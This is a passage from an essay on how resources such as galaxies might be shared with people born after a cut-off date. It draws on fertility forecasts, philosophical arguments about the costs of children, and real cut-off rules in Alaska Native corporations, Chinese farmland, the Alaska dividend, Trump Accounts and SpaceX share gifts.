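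In a newer study, *Terra Incognita: The Economics of a Shrinking World* (August 2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect a much earlier peak. According to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*, they estimate that women now have at most 2.19 children on average, just under the roughly 2.20 needed to hold a population steady in the long run. They acknowledge that the difference is within measurement error and care more about the direction. If present trends continue, they expect the population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. It would keep growing for decades after fertility fell below replacement because the large generations born earlier are still having children and older people are living longer.

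UN demographers have repeatedly lowered their own forecasts, from 11.21 billion people in 2100 in the 2015 edition to 10.18 billion in the 2024 edition. Small differences in fertility add up to large differences in population, as the UN's alternative scenarios, reported in Rigzone's *Falling Fertility Threatens Energy Demand, WoodMac Warns*, make clear. Dividing Kwa's 20 billion galaxies by each forecast gives:

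| Forecast | Population | Galaxies per head |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa's starting point | 8 billion | 2.5 |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, peak around 2056 | 9 billion | 2.2 |
| UN medium scenario, peak in 2084 | 10.3 billion | 1.9 |
| UN low scenario, 2100 | 7.0 billion | 2.9 |
| UN high scenario, 2100 | 14.3 billion | 1.4 |
| Constant 1% growth from 2026 to 2100 | 16.7 billion | 1.2 |

On these forecasts, dilution this century would be mild. An equal share would shrink by about a fifth between now and the population peak in the UN's medium scenario, and even slight economic growth would more than make up for it.

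But a falling population still has births. The UN estimates 132.5 million births in 2026, so ten years at that rate would produce more than 1.3 billion later-born people. If people go on dying at the usual ages, nearly everyone alive in 2150 will have been born after a baseline date set in this decade, whether the population is 7 billion or 14 billion. A population peak reduces dilution but not the number of people who depend on what the holders leave.

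### Fewer people with larger shares

When a population shrinks, the average share rises. With 1.5 births per woman and a replacement level of 2.1, each generation is about 71% the size of the last. After five generations, the population is under a fifth of its original size and the average share is more than five times as large.

Who gets the increase depends again on the rule. Suppose ten people form five couples, and each person holds 10 of the 100 units. Two couples have no children, two have one child and one has two. When the ten die, the four children have an average of 25 units. Under re-division, each child gets exactly 25. Under an inheritance-only rule, the two only children inherit 20 each and the two siblings inherit 10 each, which leaves the 40 units that belonged to the childless couples. If both childless couples leave everything to the same niece, who is one of the only children,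 she ends up with 60 of the 100 units, even though the first generation all held equal shares.

Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries having* (2026) cites a UN count in which 131 of 237 countries and areas, with about 68% of the world's people, have fewer than 2.1 births per woman. Qazinform gives far lower rates for 2025 in Thailand (0.87), Colombia (1.01) and Iran (1.35). In countries like these, many estates will have few direct heirs, and whom childless people name in their wills will matter more than how large families divide their estates.

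### What could restart growth

All these forecasts assume that people die at roughly the usual ages. Suppose instead that 8 billion people who have not yet had children stop dying, and that they and their descendants, who don't die either, have exactly two children per couple. That birth rate would keep the population level if people still died, but here each generation adds another 8 billion. After ten generations there are 88 billion people, and an equal share is an eleventh of its original size. But this growth is linear, so settlers spreading through space could eventually keep up with it.

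If nobody dies and couples average fewer than two children, the population approaches a ceiling. With 1.5 children per couple, each generation is three-quarters as large as the one before, and a population that starts at 8 billion levels off at 32 billion. With one child per couple, it levels off at 16 billion, whereas a mortal population with the same birth rate would eventually die out.

If couples had fewer than one child on average, as they already do in Thailand, later-born people would never outnumber the original 8 billion. A rule that reopened the allocation once most people alive had had no say in it would then never take effect. Later-born people would own less and would also be a permanent minority of voters.

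These examples also assume that people have children only once in their lives. If couples lived forever and had two more children every century, the population would double every century. Growth would then be exponential again, at about 0.7% a year.

Growth could also resume if some group went on having large families while everyone else had small ones. Suppose 1% of the world's 8 billion people belong to a group that grows by 2% a year, while the rest shrink by 0.5%. World population falls for about 130 years, to 5.2 billion, and then starts to rise. After about 185 years the group makes up half of humanity, and after 300 years it has 30 billion of the world's 32 billion people. Under re-division it would then hold about 95% of all resources, up from 1% at the start.

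This requires the group to maintain its birth rate and to keep its children as members. If every couple has four children but half the children leave and adopt the habits of the majority, the group stops growing. Current evidence is against lasting differences in fertility, at least between large populations. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick found a downward trend in fertility in 219 of the 236 countries and territories they studied. In 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a Chinese news report on their study, Fernández-Villaverde says that fertility is falling in rich and poor countries, in conservative and liberal societies, and among people of different religions. According to the report, poorer and less educated people used to have noticeably more children, but this difference is quickly disappearing.

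But we can learn very little from a national average about a group that makes up 1% of a country. In the example above, such a group has almost no effect on the total for the first century. A group's fertility rate can also fall, for example from seven children per woman to four, and still double its numbers every generation. The evidence makes rapid growth less likely but doesn't rule it out over the periods that fixed shares are supposed to last.

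It is also evidence about a world in which people work. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick speculate that modern societies make large families more expensive and childlessness less costly. Qazinform lists long education, demanding careers and high expectations of what parents will spend on each child among the reasons. If machines did the work, careers would no longer compete with children, and robots could do much of the childcare. Some people would still not want more children, but others might no longer face the obstacles that have stopped them.

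Alexander imagines rich people using artificial wombs on a large scale, which would remove the limit that pregnancy sets on family size. A thousand people who each had a million children would add a billion claimants, about as many people as are now born worldwide in seven and a half years. Forecasts based on average birth rates could not anticipate this increase, because it would depend on the wishes of a thousand people. Copying digital minds could add claimants even faster.

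### Whether parents or everyone should pay

Whatever the total is, each new claimant's share has to come from somebody. Olsaretti divides the cost of a child into the cost of care, which covers the time, effort and goods needed to raise the child, and the cost of an added member, which is whatever the child can claim as an adult. Most arguments about family policy concern care. If robots make care cheap and the stock of galaxies is fixed, the added member's claim becomes nearly the whole cost.

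She compares two ways of paying it. A non-parent and a parent start with 30 units each. The parent has a child, who later has a child too, and each person needs only one parent:

| | Non-parent | Parent | Child | Grandchild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any births | 30 | 30 | – | – |
| Everyone pays, one birth | 20 | 20 | 20 | – |
| Everyone pays, two births | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Parents pay, one birth | 30 | 0 | 30 | – |
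| Parents pay, two births | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

If everyone gives up part of their share to provide for a new claimant, the result is the same as re-division. The philosopher Eric Rakowski thinks this wrongs non-parents. *Fairness, Costs, and Procreative Justice* (Elford 2023) quotes him as writing that "babies are not brought by storks whose whims are beyond our control." Particular people decide to have a child, or have one through carelessness, and he asks what right they have to make everyone else settle for less than a fair share. On this view, parents should provide for the child from their own share.

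Steiner and Vallentyne support this by extending their point about initial shares. They think the parent in this example can no more plausibly have a child and then claim a third of the total than he could spend part of his share and then demand a new one. Vallentyne (2002) adds in *Equality and the Duties of Procreators* that parents owe this to other people rather than to the child. He argues that parents' only special duty to the child is to ensure that its life is worth living, but that everyone else is entitled not to have the birth reduce their own claims to equality.

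Rakowski's view requires far more of parents than an inheritance-only rule does, so it doesn't support such a rule. In the ten-person example, an inheritance-only rule lets Ann give her three children as much or as little of her 10 units as she likes. Under Rakowski's view, she owes each child a fair share. If a fair share is 10 units, she owes 30 and has only 10. That would cover one child's share and leave her with nothing.

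This is less harsh when parents die, because they can use their share during their lives and leave as much to their successors. A parent who doesn't die would be left with nothing for ten thousand years. Bruce Ackerman, another philosopher who thinks parents should pay, says his view doesn't prohibit population growth. In an example that Olsaretti quotes, a million people on a spaceship may have two million children if they invest so that there is enough for all of them by the time the children come of age. But where the total can't be increased, there is nothing to invest in, and Olsaretti says the view would then usually forbid people to have children at all.

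### The replies

Rakowski's argument relies on the idea that people should bear the consequences of their own choices but not those of bad luck. The simplest reply is that the child didn't choose its parents, just as the non-parents didn't choose the birth. If everyone in the ten-person example contributes to the children's shares, the non-parents lose a third of their holdings but still have as much as anyone else. If only the parents contribute, Ann's children have a quarter of what their neighbours have, because of a decision somebody else made before they existed. Someone who objects to unchosen disadvantage should find the children's position worse.

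Rakowski can answer that Ann wronged her children, or her neighbours, by having more children than she could provide for. That may be a fair complaint against Ann, but once she has nothing left to give, either the neighbours provide for the children or the children go without.

Olsaretti, quoted by Elford, makes a different objection. Rakowski's claim that non-parents have to accept less than their fair share assumes that their fair share is whatever they had before the birth. If a fair share was always an equal part of the total, however many people there turned out to be, then non-parents never had a secure claim to what they give up. It is easy to make the same assumption about a baseline date. A register that lists someone as the owner of 2.5 galaxies records what that person held on one day, and we need a further argument to show that the person may keep all of it as others arrive.

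She also thinks that holding someone responsible for a choice doesn't settle which consequences they should bear. Suppose a motorcyclist rides recklessly and gets hurt. Perhaps she should bear the consequences, but that could mean leaving her by the roadside, or taking her to hospital and charging her. Nobody thinks it means passers-by may take her motorcycle. Similarly, we might hold Ann responsible for having a child without charging her the price of a galaxy.

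Elford considers the response that other people must pay whatever Ann doesn't. He agrees that this makes them worse off through no choice of their own, but denies that it is necessarily unfair. If Abi applies for a job and Isobel then applies too, Abi's chances fall, but she has no complaint because both were free to apply. Similarly, non-parents who had an equal opportunity to have children could have imposed the same costs on everybody else. Elford concludes that making parents pay needs a separate principle about which costs people may impose on each other. He doesn't deny that one exists, and he notes that the opportunity to have children is far from equal in the real world.

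### Whether other people benefit

The most common argument for sharing the costs is that children benefit people other than their parents by growing up to work, invent things and pay for pensions. Paula Casal and Andrew Williams, whom Elford discusses, largely side with Rakowski but make an exception when a child benefits others, because the parents then haven't necessarily left those people worse off.

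Olsaretti (2013), in *Children as Public Goods?*, sees some merit in this argument but prefers her own version. She points to institutions that distribute the benefits of children. A universal pension, for example, gives childless people part of what other people's children produce, so justice may require them to share the costs. Such arguments rest on the principle that people who benefit from a joint effort should do their part. *Fair Play, Coercion, and the Costs of Children*, a reply to Olsaretti, notes that philosophers dispute both this principle and whether it applies to parents and non-parents.

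Even if non-parents should share the costs of children because they benefit from them, they may not owe much. Shields (2025), in *Children as Public Goods*, argues that philosophers have asked who should pay but neglected how much. There is a limit to the total costs that non-parents can fairly be asked to share on the grounds that they benefit.

In an economy where people no longer need to work, that limit would be low. Machines would fund the pensions, and Ann's child would take a share of the resources without making anything that Ann's neighbours couldn't get more cheaply elsewhere. The child might still be good company, or make art that people wanted because a human had made it, but these benefits would hardly justify a share as large as a galaxy. So this argument, which may be the strongest one for helping parents today, loses most of its force when a newcomer's claim would take the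 most from others.

The other replies don't depend on anyone's usefulness. Olsaretti (2017), in *Children as negative externalities?*, rejects several possible justifications for making parents bear the full costs, and argues that having children is unlike other choices people are responsible for. Her argument holds up better under automation than the appeal to pensions does, and so does the argument that the child did not choose to be born.

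### A group that has children to gain share

Both sides have trouble with people who have children in order to take resources from others. Suppose 100 people have 1 unit each and nobody dies. Ten of them form a group that wants a larger share, and each of its five couples has six children. The other 90 have no children.

| Who pays | Each outsider | Each parent | Each child | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
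| Before the births | 1 | 1 | – | 10 |
| Everyone | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 30.8 |
| The group alone, divided equally | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 10 |
| Parents give up everything, then everyone else makes up the rest | 0.83 | 0 | 0.83 | 25 |

If everyone pays, the group triples its holdings. If the children form couples and each couple also has six children, the group has 130 of the 220 people and 59% of the resources, up from a tenth two generations earlier.

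If new children dilute only their own group's shares, the group gains nothing by having them, and people whose only aim was a larger share have no reason to have more. But the 30 children each have a quarter of what an outsider has, and 90 grandchildren would bring everyone in the group down to about a thirteenth. The grandchildren's parents were among those 30 children and were poor before they made any decision, so it becomes less and less convincing to say that each family is only bearing the results of its own choices.

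The rule in the last row is meant to charge parents for having children without charging the children. It takes everything the parents have, yet the group still ends up with 25 units instead of 10. No charge on the parents can prevent this, because when nobody dies and a group has more children than parents, the children can't all have as much as outsiders unless the group's total share rises. In that case, a rule can protect outsiders' shares or give the children equal ones, but not both.

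Rawls discussed a similar case involving whole peoples, which Olsaretti describes. Two peoples start with equal wealth and equal populations. One keeps its population steady and grows wealthier, while the other adopts policies that lead to large families and ends up poorer. Rawls thought it would be unjust to make the first hand over part of its wealth to the second. This is persuasive if we think of each people as a single party that chose its policy, but less so to someone born into the poorer people, who has had no more say in that policy than members of the richer one.

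The argument from benefits gives outsiders no reason to pay for the 30 children, because the children's main effect on outsiders is to take a quarter of what they have. The argument that children don't choose to be born applies as much here as in any other case, since a child conceived to claim more resources is as innocent as any other.

On Elford's comparison with job applicants, the group has treated nobody unfairly if the outsiders could also have had six children per couple. But if every couple does so, there will be 400 people with a quarter of a unit each. The group will still have its original tenth of the resources, and everyone will have lost three-quarters of what they had. Some would have wanted large families anyway, but the rest will have had children mainly because their neighbours were having them. This seems to me the best case for the separate principle that Elford says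 Rakowski's side needs, because it gives people a reason to limit the losses they impose on each other even where nobody is treated unfairly.

As a compromise, everyone could share the cost of children up to some number per parent, and parents could pay for any beyond it. Olsaretti mentions that parents who have one child each could be treated like non-parents, since such families may impose no net cost. Britain's two-child limit on child benefits, which Shields mentions as a practical case, was a version of the same idea. The compromise has the same weakness as making the group pay, except that the burden falls only on larger families, whose later children aren't responsible for their birth order.

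The alternative is to restrict births directly. Olsaretti assumes that people have a right to decide whether to have children. She takes it to include protection against interference meant to make having children prohibitively costly, but accepts that the right has limits. Enforcing a limit on births would be a serious intrusion, and there is little reason to attempt it while fertility is falling almost everywhere.

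For human births, it seems better to err on the side of the children. If one person in a hundred belonged to such a group and the group had three children per member, re-division would shrink everyone's share by about 3% in the first generation. The children would take about twenty years to grow up, which leaves time to notice the growth and change the rule for later births.

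## Cut-off dates in real distributions

Including people born after a cut-off date usually requires the agreement of those whose own shares would shrink. Shareholders in Alaska's Native corporations have argued for decades over whether to agree, and their experience is probably the closest thing to a trial of fixed shares. Governments have also set cut-off dates for Chinese farmland and American savings accounts, while Alaska's state dividend has no permanent cut-off date.

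### Shares for everyone alive on 18 December 1971

In 1971 the US Congress ended Alaska Natives' claims to land across the state. In return it gave about 44 million acres and $962.5 million to new corporations that Natives would own. Under the U.S. Code, each Native who enrolled in a region received 100 shares in its regional corporation. Anyone born after 11:59 p.m. on 18 December 1971, the day the settlement became law, did not qualify. White's *A Tradition of Belonging* puts the number of shareholders enrolled by 1973 at roughly 74,000.

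Holders could leave their shares to heirs but could not sell them or borrow against them. The law now also lets holders give shares to children, grandchildren, great-grandchildren, nieces, nephews and siblings. This is close to an inheritance-only rule. The ban on sales resembles the one that *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* suggests for claims in space, but this law allows gifts and bequests.

The Bristol Bay Native Corporation, in south-west Alaska, started with about 5,500 shareholders. Its president, Jason Metrokin, said in KDLG's *Bristol Bay Native Corporation opens enrollment to descendants* (2025) that gifts and inheritance alone had raised the number to about 12,000. If the original 550,000 shares are all still in circulation, the average holding has fallen from 100 to about 46. Holdings vary widely because some families passed shares on early and others kept them. Hallie Bissett, who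 runs an association of village corporations, inherited three shares in the Cook Inlet regional corporation, and her quarterly dividend is sometimes $20.

In 1988 the U.S. Congress passed a law, usually known as the 1991 amendments, that lets each corporation's existing shareholders decide whether to issue new shares to Natives born after the date. They can grant each person up to 100 shares, on much worse terms than their own. The new shares can carry fewer votes or none, the holder may be unable to give them away, and they can lapse when the holder dies, with no compensation to the heirs.

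### Sealaska and Utqiaġvik

Shareholders of Sealaska, the regional corporation for south-east Alaska, voted in 2007 to admit descendants. Each descendant gets 100 shares for life on turning 18. To soften the dilution, Sealaska also gave elders 100 extra shares, which carry no votes. If every share paid the same dividend, an elder with 200 shares would get twice as much as a descendant but have the same number of votes.

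Sealaska at first kept the settlement's requirement that shareholders be at least one-quarter Native by ancestry. In June 2022, shareholders dropped this requirement for descendants. KTOO (2022) reports that the first person to enrol afterwards, Angela Michaud, had owned a single share, a gift from her grandmother. She received 100 more, and her four children can enrol when they grow up.

The vote couldn't help people born before the cut-off who are less than one-quarter Native. Sealaska's *An Update for Ineligible Descendants* (2022) explains that the corporation can't issue them stock unless Congress changes the law. So a woman born in 1970 with one Native great-grandparent may get nothing because she was born too early for the reform. Her brother, born in 1973, gets 100 shares, though the settlement had excluded him for being born too late.

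The Ukpeaġvik Iñupiat Corporation (UIC) is the village corporation for Utqiaġvik, on Alaska's north coast. In 2017, its shareholders passed a proposal recommending new shares for descendants. According to Alaska Public Media's *ANCSA made only Natives born before December 1971 corporate shareholders* (2021), the board formed a committee to study the idea but had issued no new shares by December 2021. UIC's chief executive wrote that the proposal did not specify which rights the new stock should carry.

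Justin Mitchak Gatten, then 37, owned ten UIC shares from his mother. He was renting an ageing metal hut outside Utqiaġvik with his wife and four children because he couldn't find a plot to build on. UIC owns 340 square miles nearby, or around 70 acres for each of its 3,000 or so owners, though much of it has no road access. It offers house plots only to original shareholders. Gatten had inherited two plots from his grandparents, neither of which could be reached by road, and when he tried to exchange one, the only alternatives were beside the town's sewage lagoon.

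His case shows why the rights attached to a share matter. UIC's dividends had exceeded $1,000 in only two of the previous six years, so a few more shares would have added little to his income. The right to a house plot would have helped him a great deal, but he missed it because of his birth date.

### The arguments over dilution

When shareholders vote to admit descendants, they dilute their own dividends, which some older people in villages with few jobs rely on to pay their bills. They also reduce their own influence, and well-paid directors may lose their seats.

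Gerad Godfrey, a shareholder and former director of the Afognak corporation, near Kodiak, adds an argument based on the original shareholders' sacrifice. Afognak was paying about $20,000 a year to people with 100 shares, thanks to its government contracting business. He told Alaska Public Media that the original shareholders had made this possible by leaving the profits from early timber harvests in the company, while cousins at another corporation bought boats and outboard motors.

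Godfrey was born in 1972. He grew up watching three older siblings collect thousands of dollars. He once refused to help his father campaign for a seat on a Native corporation's board, saying it wasn't his corporation. He later inherited some of his grandmother's shares. He still opposes new shares for descendants and has held back from giving his children any of his own, partly because he thinks going without made him value the shares more.

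His argument from sacrifice is Madison's point about improvements. It supports a larger claim to the contracting business, which people built by forgoing income, than to the land and timber they started with. It also favours people who went without in the early years, but some present shareholders, including Godfrey, were children then or inherited their shares later.

Supporters of enrolment mostly give reasons other than money. Joe Nelson, who chaired Sealaska's board, called the worry about dilution a Western way of thinking and said a Native corporation should act in the interests of the next generations. Others say that descendants need time to learn the business before the original shareholders die. Bissett's three shares pay her almost nothing, but owning them let her win a seat on the board.

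Corporations can also adjust how many shares they issue and when:

| Corporation | What a descendant receives |
|---|---|
| Sealaska | 100 shares at 18, for life |
| Doyon | 30 shares at birth and 70 more at 18 |
| Kuukpik | 50 shares, then five a year for ten years |
| Bering Straits | 50 shares |
| Bristol Bay | 20 shares, for life |
| UIC and Afognak | None, as of December 2021 |

Bristol Bay's small grant of 20 shares per descendant limits the dilution of existing shareholders' stakes. The corporation expects up to 12,000 descendants to enrol, which would add 240,000 shares to the original 550,000 and reduce an existing holder's fraction of the total by about 30%. A grant of 100 shares each would reduce it by 69%. Metrokin still aims for existing dividends to keep rising. If every share paid the same dividend, total payments would have to grow by 44% under the 20-share grant to keep the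 dividend per share unchanged.

When a Bristol Bay descendant dies, their shares return to the corporation, which can issue them to someone younger. The first families' original shares still pass to heirs as property, so only descendants hold something like Jefferson's usufruct, a right of use that ends at death. If descendants stopped dying, the corporation would have to create new shares for every birth.

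### How opinion changed in Bristol Bay

Support for opening enrolment grew slowly. Bristol Bay Native Corporation (2024) reports that 27% of shareholders favoured it in 1984, 47% in 1994 and 69% in 2014, though in 2014 half made their support conditional on no loss of dividends or other benefits. The 2024 figure of 72% isn't strictly comparable, because that survey also included descendants of original shareholders, who had more to gain. But in the vote on 4 October 2025, which was open only to shareholders, about 86% of the votes were in favour.

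The corporation gives a likely reason for part of the change. By 2024, around 60% of its shareholders had received their shares as gifts or bequests, and they could vote on whether to keep relying on inheritance. They were younger than the original holders, and many had relatives who had missed out. Corporation staff elsewhere say their impression is that original shareholders have also become more receptive.

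Shareholders of another regional corporation, Bering Straits Native Corporation, also approved enrolment on the day of the Bristol Bay vote, according to its *2025 Annual Meeting Election Results* (2025). GAO's *Regional Alaska Native Corporations*, a federal audit published about forty years after the settlement, found that five of the 13 regional corporations had voted to admit people born later. By the end of 2025, at least eight of the 12 still in existence had done so. Village corporations have moved much more slowly. By late 2021, only about half a dozen of more than 150 had issued new shares, perhaps because a small company can't easily afford the lawyers, actuaries and years of meetings required.

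### Meitan's rule for farmland

Rural China moved from re-dividing land towards fixed holdings. When collective farming ended around 1980, villages kept ownership of the land and contracted plots to households, usually by headcount. Many then readjusted the plots every few years, taking land from households that had shrunk and giving it to those that had grown.

In 1987 Meitan, a county in Guizhou province, began testing a different rule, under which a household would get no more land when somebody was born or married into it and lose none when somebody died or left. In 1993 the central government recommended this rule nationwide and told villages to extend their land contracts by 30 years. The Rural Land Contracting Law of 2002 then barred villages from readjusting land during a contract. It allowed exceptions in special circumstances such as natural disasters, but only with the support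 of two-thirds of the villagers or their representatives and the approval of local officials.

A 2018 amendment to the law also provides for another 30 years when the current contracts expire. In a village whose contract began in 1998, the extended term would run until 2058. Somebody born there in 1999 would be about 59 before a new division could take place.

The contract belongs to the household, so a newborn without land isn't excluded in quite the same way as a child without Native shares. Suppose a couple with two children received land for four people. If one child leaves, and the other stays, marries and has two children, six people live off land for four. Another couple, who had three children, may end up farming land for five people by themselves once the children have left. Each newcomer reduces the land per person only within their own family, as under any inheritance-only rule.

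Women are in a particularly awkward position because they usually move to their husband's village when they marry. The 2002 law stops a woman's home village from taking back her land until she receives some in the new village. But her land is part of her parents' plot, perhaps many miles away, and under the Meitan rule the new village has no duty to give her any.

Under the law, villages should give newcomers any land they have set aside, newly reclaimed or received back from households that gave it up voluntarily. But the law caps the land set aside at 5% of a village's farmland and forbids villages without such a reserve from creating one. If a village of 100 people keeps back 5% and divides the rest equally, the reserve is enough to give about five newcomers an equal plot. If the population grew by 1% a year, the reserve would run out about five years into a 30-year contract.

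The main economic argument for fixed plots is that people won't improve land they may soon lose. Jacoby, Li and Rozelle tested this in *Hazards of Expropriation* (2002) by estimating the risk that a village would reallocate each plot. Farmers used less organic fertiliser, which benefits the soil for years, on plots they were more likely to lose. But the economists calculated that secure tenure would have brought only minimal efficiency gains in the area they studied. The fertiliser evidence isn't conclusive, because secure plots may have other advantages, such as making it safer to rent out land while working in a city.

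Farmers generally did not ask for the change either. Kung and Liu surveyed eight counties for a 1997 article on farmers' preferences about land tenure and were surprised to find that most preferred to keep periodic readjustments. Those farmers knew they might lose land in the next round, but also that they might gain some if a son married or a grandchild was born. The Meitan rule removed both the risk of losing land and the insurance of gaining it when a family grew.

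### Counting again every year in Alaska

Alaska avoids the problem by making a new list of recipients every year. The Alaska Permanent Fund invests at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties, and since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from the earnings. James Bennett's proposal for an income from space resources, by contrast, needs a single headcount at the start.

The state's first plan was less generous to newcomers. A 1980 law would have paid each adult $50 for every year of residence since Alaska became a state in 1959. An adult who had lived there since then would have received $1,050, one who had arrived a year earlier $50, and children nothing. In *Zobel v. Williams* (1982), the US Supreme Court struck down the law. Alaska had argued that it was rewarding residents for their past contributions. The court held that this was not a legitimate reason for a state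 to treat its citizens unequally, and warned that such reasoning could divide them into permanent classes.

This is Godfrey's argument from sacrifice, made by a government instead of a shareholder. The ruling limits states but not private corporations, which may still favour their founders. So two neighbours in Alaska can receive equal dividends from the state but very unequal ones as owners of a company, depending on when they were born.

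Under the rule that replaced the 1980 law, children receive the same dividend as adults. People now generally qualify by living in Alaska for the whole calendar year before they apply, and a baby born during that year can qualify through a parent. A baby born on 31 December can therefore receive the next dividend, while one born a day later has to wait another year. The later baby misses one payment rather than a lifetime of payments.

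Each birth slightly dilutes everyone's dividend. If the state divided $600 million among 600,000 people, each would receive $1,000, and 6,000 extra babies would reduce that to about $990. The incentive to have children for the money is weak, because eighteen dividends of $1,000 total $18,000, far less than it costs to raise a child. This argument wouldn't apply if each birth brought a family a galaxy.

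Residents don't own a share of the Permanent Fund that they can sell or leave to an heir, and they lose their place in it if they move away. The state constitution reserves the fund's principal for investments that produce income, so one generation can't legally spend it all. The dividend comes from the fund's earnings, so it doesn't depend on anyone dying, unlike Paine's payments, which come from estates. If residents never died and the population kept growing, the payments would get smaller, but a newborn would still receive as much as the oldest resident.

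The rule guarantees equal payments but no particular amount. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money set aside for dividends, and a year later the Alaska Supreme Court confirmed that the legislature has to approve the payment each year. Residents received $3,284 each in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. Children's payments are cut by the same amount as adults', though children can't vote.

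### A thousand dollars for four years of births

Trump Accounts, which the US government created by a 2025 law and launched in July 2026, are investment accounts that a child generally can't draw on before the year they turn 18. Any child under 18 with a Social Security number can have one, but the government's $1,000 deposit goes only to US citizens born from 1 January 2025 to 31 December 2028. Los Angeles Times' *Trump Accounts* (2026) notes that this window covers Donald Trump's current term.

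Under the present rules, a child born on 31 December 2024 or in 2029 could have an account, but it would start empty unless Congress extended the deposit or somebody else paid. *'Trump accounts' of $1,000 now available for babies*, a report in The Spokesman-Review, gives a projected cost of $17 billion through 2028 and notes that 3.6 million children were born in the country in 2025. The expense makes a time limit understandable, but it doesn't explain why children born in these four years deserve the money more than those born in the next four.

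A child born inside the window gets the money only if an adult claims the account and requests the deposit. On 1 October 2026 the Treasury automatically opened accounts for more than 60 million children, bringing the total to nearly 70 million. Brad Gerstner, an investor who helped develop the programme, estimated that about nine in ten were still unclaimed in late November (ConsumerAffairs, *Millions of Trump Accounts for kids are still unclaimed*). Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis expect each extra step to reduce participation and to pose particular barriers for low-income families.

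Family money will also matter far more than the deposit. The administration estimates that the $1,000 deposit will grow to $6,000 by age 18, which implies a return of about 10.5% a year. Relatives and others may add up to $5,000 a year. At the same return, a child whose family paid in the maximum every year would have around $245,000, about 40 times as much as a child with the government's deposit alone.

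Private donors have begun to cover birth years that the deposit misses. Michael and Susan Dell pledged $250 each to 25 million children, and Hindustan Times' *Trump Accounts* reports that their gift is for those born from 2016 to 2024 in ZIP codes with a median household income below $150,000. Business Today's *Trump Accounts hit $1 billion in family and friend contributions* reports that Frank Slootman, the chairman of the software company Snowflake, and his wife Brenda will give $1,000 to every child in Montana born in 2023 or 2024. Both gifts go to children born just too early for the deposit, whose parents can already object to the unfairness and thank a donor. Children who will be born in 2029 don't yet have anyone to complain for them.

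The Treasury's rules for such gifts give each one a cut-off date. Mondaq's *Treasury Issues Temporary Regulations On Trump Accounts And Contributions* explains that a donor has to pay the same amount to everyone in a class defined by objective criteria, including birth year and place. The class must generally include at least 5,000 children, and the donor and the Treasury have to agree on a record date. Anyone born after that date is excluded from the gift and would need another donor.

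### A SpaceX share for every American child

On 19 October 2026, Elon Musk wrote that he would give "every kid in America" one of his SpaceX shares the following year, and that this would be "the first of many". The Korea Times' *Musk says will give SpaceX share to 'every kid in America'* (2026) noted that he gave no details of how it would work. The United States has about 73 million people under 18.

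Musk doubled the offer five weeks later. SpaceX (2026) announced on 25 November that it would contribute one newly issued share to every "currently active" Trump Account, and that Musk would match it from his own holdings. He said the company's shares would arrive in December 2026 and his own in June 2027, when a restriction on transferring his stock expires. At the end of November the promise was more definite, but no child had received a share under it.

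It was also unclear who would qualify. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Free SpaceX Shares* reports that SpaceX hadn't defined "currently active" or announced a record date. If every account counts, about 70 million children will receive two shares each, together worth around $255 at the announcement-day price. If only claimed accounts count and Gerstner's estimate is right, about 7 million will receive them, and the total cost will fall from nearly $18 billion to less than $2 billion.

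Lin (2026) calculates who would pay for the company's half in *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share*. SpaceX had 13.58 billion shares, so issuing 70 million more would dilute every existing holding by about 0.5%. Musk owns roughly 45% of the company and would bear close to half of this dilution. Because the new shares carry one vote each and many of the old ones carry ten, existing holders would lose only about 0.1% of their voting power, and Musk would still control about 82% of the votes. After both gifts, the children would together own about 1% of SpaceX and have almost no say in running it.

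Children born after the record date would get neither of the first two shares. But on 26 November Musk wrote that he would donate another share to every child in America each year. If he did, a baby born in 2028 could collect about 18 shares by adulthood, more than a teenager who qualified for the first gift but soon grew too old for the rest. Lin notes that neither Musk nor SpaceX has said how the annual gift would work. At 73 million shares a year, Musk's present holding would last more than 80 years. A newborn would keep receiving shares only if Musk still wanted to give them or had bound himself to do so.

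Missing the gift means losing $255, but the loss would be far larger if SpaceX grew as much as Musk hopes. Khaleej Times' *Elon Musk says he will give two SpaceX shares* (2026) quotes him as saying that SpaceX could be worth about a million times the current world economy if it settles other planets and harnesses a millionth of the Sun's energy, goals that he calls "absurdly difficult". With a world economy of about $120 trillion and no change in the number of shares, that would make each share worth nearly $9 billion. A child born a week after the record date could then have over $17 billion less than an older sibling who received the two shares.

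### Pressure to reopen a date

In Bristol Bay, opinion moved towards the people the cut-off date had excluded, but shares were passing from the first holders to their children over the same period. The 86% vote is therefore less encouraging than it looks. If holders didn't die and seldom gave shares away, the electorate would stay as it was at the start. The better comparison for that case is the 1984 survey, which found 27% in favour when far fewer shares had changed hands. Original shareholders may have become more favourable since then, but nobody has separated any such change from the effect of new voters.

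Alaskan shareholders were also voting mainly to admit their own relatives. Bristol Bay's new shares go only to people who can prove they descend from an original shareholder's family or were adopted into it. Shareholders with no children still lose by the vote, but many shareholders could expect a grandchild or niece to gain what they gave up. It is much harder to predict how the owners of distant galaxies would vote on admitting the descendants of people they had never met.

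Pressure to revise shares also works only if somebody has the power to revise them. Congress could amend the Alaskan settlement because it had authority over the corporations, but it left the decision to the existing shareholders, whose shares would be diluted. In China, the national government used similar authority to stop land readjustments that many farmers wanted to continue. If nobody could change a division of space, even a shift in opinion as large as Bristol Bay's would have no effect.

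Wages made all these cut-off dates easier to live with. Villagers without land could look for work in the cities, and a child who misses a $1,000 deposit can later earn that much in a few weeks. Wages also helped holders be generous, since most people who vote to dilute a dividend don't live on it. The Alaskans with the strongest reason to object were older people in villages with few jobs. In an economy where work no longer pays, every holder would be in their position and every newcomer would need a share more than Gatten did. We can't predict from the Alaskan votes which group would prevail.

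The corporations could also offer existing holders some protection because they expected their profits to grow. Growth could keep each holder's dividend from falling in dollars as newcomers joined, but each holder's fraction of the total would still shrink.

Even successful reform was slow. A woman born in Bristol Bay in January 1972 was 53 when the shareholders voted to let her enrol, though she had been able to earn a living while she waited. The 20 shares she could then apply for would expire when she died.

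## Digital minds as new claimants

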